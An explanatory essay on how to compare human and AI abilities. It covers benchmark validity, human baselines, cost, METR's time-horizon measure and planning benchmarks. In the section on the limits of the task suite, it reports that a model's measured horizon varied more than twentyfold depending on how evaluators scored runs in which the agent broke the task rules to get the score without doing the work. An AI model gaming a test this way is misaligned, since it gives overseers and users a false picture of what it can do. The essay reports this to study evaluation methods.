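# Choosing measurable dimensions for comparing human and AI abilities

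## What a fair comparison between people and machines requires

Before running any tests, researchers who compare human and AI abilities must choose a dimension. A dimension is one quality, such as planning or originality, on which they can rank or score people and machines on a common scale. Much of the disagreement about whether AI has caught up with people starts with this choice.

Two people can agree on every fact about a language model and still rank it differently against an ordinary adult, because they care about different abilities. A language model is a program that writes text and has no body. One person might care about long-horizon planning, which means choosing and revising a long series of dependent steps towards a distant goal, and about what a system can bring about in the physical world. She puts the model behind the adult, since it cannot carry a box upstairs on its own.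 The other cares about creativity and puts the model ahead because it can write twenty usable story openings in a minute.

There are reasons to compare people and machines on planning, and reasons to compare them on creativity. Success at a planned goal is easy to check, such as whether a box has been carried upstairs. Long plans also expose weaknesses that short answers hide, because one bad step can spoil everything after it. But somebody has to think of the aim a plan serves. Discoveries and works of art begin with new ideas, and many people regard having them as the most human ability of all. Creativity is harder to measure because judges disagree about what counts as a good new idea, and tests of creativity have not settled the dispute. Two judges might reach opposite verdicts on the same work if only one of them reserves the word "creative" for ideas that experts come to value.

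In practice, people seem to switch dimensions from one task to the next. The journalism and communication students interviewed for *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* did not generally ask whether people or AI were more capable overall. One had spent two and a half hours on a news story, saw an AI system produce three versions within seconds, and conceded that it was better at standardised news writing. The students judged differently when the work depended on knowledge of a community or on information that would not fit in a prompt.

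In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. He chose typing so that the machine would be judged only on its conversation, not on its body. Some forty years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a "total" Turing test, which requires a robot to be indistinguishable from a person in how it acts among physical objects as well as in what it says. *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter published by the OECD, gives a reason to prefer Harnad's test, because people's grasp of language rests on their experience of the world and it is unclear whether any amount of text can make up for lacking that experience.

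### What the comparison is for

An employer considering whether an AI system could replace a worker needs to know how much of the job it finishes, how reliably and at what price. A general score for intelligence is a poor guide to this. The OECD chapter argues that human-level ability may be irrelevant to predicting whether workers lose their jobs, because new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what the person did. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a companion chapter by Hernández-Orallo, adds that people usually pick up new subtasks around the machine, such as setting its goals and monitoring its decisions. He also wants people to take tests with the tools they normally use, since almost nobody now writes without a spell-checker. For this purpose, the natural comparison is between ways of getting the job done, some of which combine people and machines.

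Assessing danger calls for a different dimension, goal achievement, which is whether a system can bring about a specified outcome by any method. A machine that helps somebody make a poison is just as dangerous if it uses a route no chemist would take, and one success in many attempts may be enough. Lacking a body also matters less than it would in a warehouse job if a human accomplice can do the physical work. The comparison with people still matters, because a system that outperforms students raises different concerns from one that outperforms specialists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. Developers who skip the human comparison must explain why and offer some other reference point.

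For other researchers, who want to know how closely a machine's mind resembles ours, a high score can be the wrong result. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" AI, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" AI, which shares their errors, doubts and disagreements. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks (standard test sets) on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on all nine would therefore have answered differently from the people in the sample. Ying and colleagues do not extend the argument to fields such as theorem proving, where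 copying human mistakes may do harm.

### From ability to score

Legal judgement and planning skill can't be observed directly. Psychologists call such abilities constructs and infer them through a series of steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for AI benchmarks. The designer defines the construct, picks a task that should draw on it, picks a rule for scoring the task, and then uses the score to make a claim about the construct. In the benchmark GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the rule is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the intended ability.

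Small design decisions can weaken a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The designers of 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and only 32.4% compared results with a human baseline.

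The bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass before they can practise, shows how an inference from a test result to other abilities can hold for people but fail for a machine. When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed "human-level performance" on professional tests, and *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* describes the bar result as perhaps the most widely publicised of them. The exam need not test whether a person can talk to a client, remember last week's meeting or notice when a question makes no sense, because people who pass can usually do these things too. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's more general view that one sophisticated performance lets us infer many other abilities in a person but not in a machine.

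Bar exams also overweight subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, as *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* points out in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Martínez's re-evaluation put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of people who had passed, and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. Martínez regards essay writing as closer to a lawyer's daily work, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. These figures describe a model from 2023. A better model would score higher, but that would not make the exam a better measure of the ability to practice law.

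Even for people, a bar exam score is weaker evidence of legal ability than it seems. A Nevada study compared new lawyers' bar exam results with ratings by supervisors, peers and judges. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam Study Findings* (2023) reports a "negligible, although positive" relation between multiple-choice scores and rated effectiveness, though judges' ratings correlated modestly with scores on the written parts. The survey covered recently admitted lawyers, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does bar exam performance predict subsequent success as a lawyer?* (2024), so it could not show how people who failed would have done. The study is therefore a reason not to read much into a high score, but a weaker reason to doubt the pass mark.

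The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, has firmer support. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites decades of studies in which the test was the strongest single predictor of first-year grades, and concludes that a model with full marks has reached a ceiling that only people had reached before. But those correlations come from people, and applying them to models would require evidence that models with higher LSAT scores also do better legal work.

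Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express this missing step formally. In the usual model, the score on test item *i* is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the hidden trait, λ_i is the strength with which the item responds to it, α_i is a fixed offset and ε_i is noise. A test has measurement invariance for a group *g* if F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of scores. In words, members of the group who have a given level of the trait score just as everybody else at that level does. If the λ_i differ between people and language models, equal totals need not mean equal amounts of the trait.

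On personality tests, a model's scores can easily resemble people's without meaning the same thing. In one sample, human averages ran from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle, because some items are reverse-scored. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and build new ones. Their argument seems strong for claims about minds, to the extent that nobody has checked invariance, meaning whether the test measures the same thing in people and models. An employer only needs the score to predict performance on the job, and a trial on the work itself will show whether it does.

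### Which people, under what conditions

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine, under stated conditions. Without one, "better than humans" has no definite meaning. The choice of group can determine whether the people or the machine perform better. Chess is a rare exception, because programs beat even the best player alive.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to capture both the range of human ability and what schooling adds. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, uses three groups of twelve people: high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing experiments, the organisers recruited 24 researchers with experience of the problems,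 paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's score, and any one person may not have reached it on every task. Hernández-Orallo warns against treating the human average as the threshold and prefers to report where a machine falls in the distribution of human scores.

A fair comparison also depends on the time, tools and pay people are given. The AwarenessBench participants had up to about five hours and received $70 if their answers passed the quality checks. They could use calculators but not search engines or chatbots. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online workers earned £15 an hour and averaged 18 questions in about 53 minutes, or three minutes a question. They could consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively,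 so their results partly measure how people perform with AI. TasteVal limited AI help more precisely. People and AI systems had the same computing budget, time limit and AI model for writing code, but the people had to design and interpret the experiments unaided.

A weak human baseline makes a machine look better by comparison. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study of 195 medical questions from Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians' answers. The physicians were replying on a public forum, so their answers don't show medicine at its best. Critics can also make the opposite mistake and hold machines to a standard that people do not meet, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

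### Performance and competence

Even with a sound baseline, a comparison shows only how people and machines performed on the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is how it behaves when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. In other cases, poor performance reflects a real lack of competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case only its vocal tract kept it from using language, but it never acquired the grammar.

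Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons "species-fair", all from research on image recognition:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier while people notice nothing. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the retina first, the changes needed to fool the machine also misled people who saw the pictures briefly.
- Give people machine limits. Classifiers had labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" and the like. People who had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
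- Fit the task to each party. People recognise objects from small patches of a picture down to some critical size, then fail abruptly, whereas machines seemed to decline gradually. Machines showed the same abrupt drop once researchers used patches selected for machines.

Test conditions can also make a language model look less able than it is. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people beat models at tracking grammar through nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. A model may also fail a problem when limited to a small amount of "thinking" text and solve it when allowed more.

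Identical conditions can put people or machines at a disadvantage, which complicates the rule in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that both should work under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of fatigue, which affects people over many trials but not algorithms. However, someone who can always blame the conditions can excuse any failure. To prevent this, Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. He could find no such obstacle to explain why image networks of the time stayed near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. How much effort to put into looking for obstacles depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer may only need to know how well a system performs under the conditions of the job, but someone assessing danger needs to know more,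 because a later user may find a prompt that the testers missed.

### Strength and cost

A score also leaves out the money, computing and time used to obtain it, so a fair comparison should report these alongside strength, which is how well a system does compared with people. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. Online workers averaged about 64% on a comparable set. But o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. The model attempted every puzzle 1,024 times and produced about 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) over 100 puzzles.

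These are historical figures, and the later ARC-AGI-3 replaces static puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments. At the time, o3 was stronger than the person but cost about 600 times as much. An employer who needed puzzles solved would have hired the person, but the cost would hardly have mattered to a well-funded attacker or to someone for whom a single answer was worth a million dollars.

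People who compare minds disagree about whether a score should account for the resources used. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024) argues that when two systems perform equally well, efficiency should help decide which is more intelligent, but concedes that nobody has a clear way to adjust for it. Hernández-Orallo would count data, computing and any hidden human labour. Part of the difficulty is deciding where to start counting, since the $3,000 figure for o3 leaves out the cost of training it and the $5 figure for the person leaves out years of upbringing and schooling.

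## The length of task an AI can finish

Comparisons can take account of time as well as cost. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, now one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It ranks AI systems by the length of task they can finish, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. Most of the team worked at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

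The time horizon describes how difficult a task an AI agent can manage, measured by the time the task takes a person. An agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI system can work on its own, but METR leaves the agent's own time out of the calculation. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its figures.

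Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets researchers compare 2019 models and current ones on a single scale, which no ordinary benchmark could do. Most tests soon reach saturation, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish them. But every 2019 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for current models.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR starts by choosing tasks. The original suite had 170, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

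METR next times people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the original tasks because they had no usable times for them. Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR records the share of successes.

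Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, β is the drop in the log-odds of success for each doubling of task length.

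For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. The log-odds of success are 0 at the 50% horizon and ln 4, or about 1.386, at the 80% horizon. The two horizons are log₂(289/27), or about 3.42, doublings apart, so the log-odds fall by 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, each time the task length doubles. A 16-hour (960-minute) task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are about −0.7 and the chance of success is about 33%.

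The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Even where the curve is steepest, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only about ten percentage points. A model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours would fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person 27 minutes, and would still finish a third of those that take two working days. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) explained that its code had included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

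### The readings so far

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days across models from this period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR also measured some of the models again. The figures below are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

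| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for older models and raised them for newer ones, so progress looks faster on the new suite. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. For all models since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old figures for the earliest ones. Progress speeds up on both suites, but how much depends partly on which tasks METR happened to add.

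By March 2026 the top model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite.

METR has always trusted the trend more than any single measurement. If a suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up together and the slope of the trend hardly changes. Errors in the level also affect forecasts less than errors in the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if all horizons were half as long as measured, models would reach a one-month horizon about seven months later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it nearly five years later.

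### Where the tasks run out

Fitting the curve requires data near the point where it crosses 50%, and there is very little for the best models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. The shortage began earlier, with shorter tasks. The critique *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the progress of 2025 fell in the range from one to four hours, where the suite had just 14 tasks.

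The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Counting only successful attempts tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are, because slow workers are more likely to have given up. But the tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them. METR tried to correct for the noise and found that the longest horizons might have to come down by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

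Because there are so few tasks near the top of the range, changes to the data can shift the estimated horizon in unexpected ways. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower and move the point where it crosses 50% to the right. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public had a larger effect, cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 was good at a handful of optimisation problems among them.

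OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, shows the limits of the suite most clearly. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the rules. METR's reviewers routinely look for such runs, where an agent gets the score by some trick instead of doing the work. An employer would count them as failures, but someone assessing danger might not want to dismiss all of them, since a system that gets round a test's rules has still achieved something. The more basic problem is that one scoring decision could change the estimate more than twentyfold, which would be unlikely if the suite had plenty of long tasks that the model clearly failed.

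### Half the time, or nearly every time

Anyone who uses the time horizon must also choose a success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven. The doubling times at the two success rates were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days. The choice therefore greatly affects estimates of what a model can do today, but has much less effect on estimates of how fast models are improving.

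*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) drew attention to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Its title suggests a simple model in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying. On that model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured gaps are wider. This seems to be because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a machine, which makes the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

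In other data too, repeated runs of an AI on the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. METR says that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at every set of repeated runs by one AI on one task. They found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

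A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to what happens when somebody tries the same task again. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time, but if the model can't do the task at all, all five will fail. An employer who learns which tasks the system always gets right might get a success rate above 50% by assigning it only those.

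METR (2026) says in a note on its method's limitations that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. The current task suite cannot reliably measure a 99% horizon. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure depends on the shape of the curve and very little data. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure the horizon properly. If even 2% of them were broken, no model could reach 99% and every model's horizon would be zero.

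Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google, tested reliability with tasks so easy that almost any failure is surprising. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, they wrote 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The tasks are single questions with no tools, so that the results reflect the model and not its harness.

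The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to get all four variants in a group right, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4%. Most of this drop would occur even if errors were independent, because four independent attempts at 96 to 98% would all succeed 85 to 92% of the time. The errors seem to be spread across many groups, since failures confined to a few would have lowered the average less. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

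These percentages don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The first prompt in each group was included only if at least one of five leading models failed it in four tries, and reviewers kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The exam is better evidence about the difference between getting something right once and getting it right every time.

A person who gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices a mistake, would complete twenty steps in a row only 54% of the time. Noticing mistakes makes long tasks possible, and AI agents have improved at it. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent and 2 of 32 by o1, a later model.

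### Long tasks without much planning

The main objection to using the time horizon as a measure of planning is that some tasks, such as copying out a telephone directory, take weeks but need no plan. METR replies that its tasks are coherent units of work that nobody could easily split up. It would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

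This deals with the telephone directory example, but it doesn't show that people spend the hours planning. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had half forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. A language model reads in moments and seldom needs such reminders.

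Failed runs show more directly what stops the models. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools accounted for only 4 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 6 of o1's 32. METR's category covered only plans that looked unworkable and tools that did not fit the purpose. In that narrow sense, planning was not the usual obstacle for these two models, both now old. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it. These could also count as planning failures in a wider sense, because someone with a good grasp of a distant goal would know that the work was unfinished.

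To test whether longer tasks are harder for AI, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which of 26 systems solved it, and compared this with the human time. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The time people spent on instructions may partly explain this flat stretch, since it adds minutes to a short task without making it harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that longer tasks, if they can be built, could contain another flat stretch.

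Their method also gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't refer to minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved estimates of the horizon do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, with minutes as convenient labels. This makes little difference when ranking models, but it matters more for the claim that a model can do what takes a person four hours.

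Task length seems a reasonable stand-in for difficulty in software work but a weak one for planning. Puzzles and simulated businesses test planning more directly. ADeLe, a system for rating test questions, treats length as one of many scales and calls it Volume.

### Whose hours

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR timed both the people who maintained its software and outside contractors on real problems from that software. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the problems with both times, the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The maintainers' simplest job, writing comments in ten files, took them under five minutes, but the agents failed at it in all 30 runs.

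METR accepts the point and advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. If the ratios held generally, the same horizon would equal roughly 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced colleague's time. The ratios come from a handful of problems in one codebase, so this is only a rough guide, but an employer replacing experienced staff should expect the horizon to be much shorter than the stated one.

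Kwa and colleagues put the human attempts through the same calculation and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, even though the contractors had up to eight hours for each task. METR thinks this is artificially low because its payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks for the task length at which a model's success rate and the human success rate cross, so its estimates depend heavily on how well people did. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors did on the longest tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes instead of an absurd 444 billion. The estimated date at which models catch up with people would move much less, from early to late 2026.

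### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, few mistakes ruin the attempt, and nobody else is involved. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and counted how many applied to each of the longer tasks. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

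METR again argues that its estimate of the trend is more reliable than its estimate of the level. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. This is some reassurance about the pace of improvement, though even the messier half was tidy compared with office work. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result, not just whether it passes automatic tests.

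METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to tasks beyond software, including driving and operating a computer through its screen, though with weaker data. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains, from very different starting points. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpret images poorly. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours for software tasks.

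The method fails in some domains because longer tasks there are not reliably harder for AI. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between the time a person needs and AI success. OpenAI found no link between the price of a freelance software job, which should reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success at it. Thomas Kwa, first author on the original paper, says he still doesn't know why.

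## Planning tested on puzzles and a simulated shop

Some researchers test planning more directly with puzzles that require little else. Many of these puzzles come from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, where a plan has an exact definition.

A planning problem consists of a set of rules, a start and a goal. The rules list the facts that can be true or false, such as "the red block is on the table", and the actions that change them. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(a), which are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it. It also makes some facts true, add(a), and others false, del(a). If *s* contains all of pre(a), the action is possible and leads to a new state

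s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is the old state with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts put in. A plan is a list of actions. It is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less, where cost may simply be the number of steps.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give a small example with four coloured blocks. Red stands on blue, yellow stands on orange, and the lower two blocks are on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. A single hand moves one block at a time, and only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it. Four actions are enough:

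| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| Put yellow down | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

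A plan that began by picking up orange would fail at once, because yellow is on top of it. GPT-4's six-step plan was valid but not optimal, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table.

A program can check any such plan by confirming that the first action's preconditions hold, updating the facts, repeating this for each later action, and comparing the final state with the goal. This takes little work even for a long plan, whereas finding a plan may mean searching a huge number of sequences. The checker also accepts valid plans the test's designers never thought of, so nobody has to judge whether an unusual answer is good, as people must in tests of creativity.

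### Blocks with and without familiar names

PlanBench has 600 block-stacking problems with up to five blocks, and the longest optimal plan has 16 steps. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of them (34.3%). A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), gave 50 people one problem each. Of the 39 (78%) who produced a valid plan, 35 found an optimal one, although participants weren't asked for optimal plans. An earlier draft with the same title (2023) mentions a bonus for a valid plan, so participants had some reason to try. With a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gap between 78% and 34%.

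The benchmark also includes a version with disguised names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still gives every rule, and a planning program would treat the two versions as the same problem. GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 600, and to 12 when the names were random strings of characters. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as strong evidence that GPT-4 had been matching patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning from the rules.

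The people in the study saw only the ordinary names. Someone told to "feast object b from object c" would probably make more mistakes too, so the drop doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 plans differently from people. But a fall almost to zero suggests that GPT-4 made little use of the rules it was given.

Feedback helped GPT-4 with the ordinary names but hardly at all with the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 ordinary problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a checking program point out its errors for up to 15 rounds, after which GPT-4 solved 41 of them. With disguised names, it solved 5 of 50. The people had worked without a checker, so their 78% is a fair comparison only for GPT-4's first attempts.

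These results are now out of date. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did much better on PlanBench than earlier models but was still far from saturating it. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with an established planning program and concluded that the models still needed such programs alongside them to perform consistently.

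### Language models against planning programs

For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new and much harder problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including lift scheduling, parcel delivery and block-stacking with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. The current version of the paper includes models from 2026.

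| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program, depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. It also solved 31 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with Gemini's 16. The two seem to be about level overall and good at different things.

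Disguising the names as random strings no longer ruins the result. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that in four of the domains it often recognised a familiar puzzle, which might have let it draw on examples from its training. In the other four it never did. Yet the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the first and from 141 to 134 in the second. These figures do not fit the old explanation that models only match familiar words.

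The language models need clusters of specialised chips and far more energy than the planning programs, which usually finish within seconds on a single core. The test accepts any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say the planning programs keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

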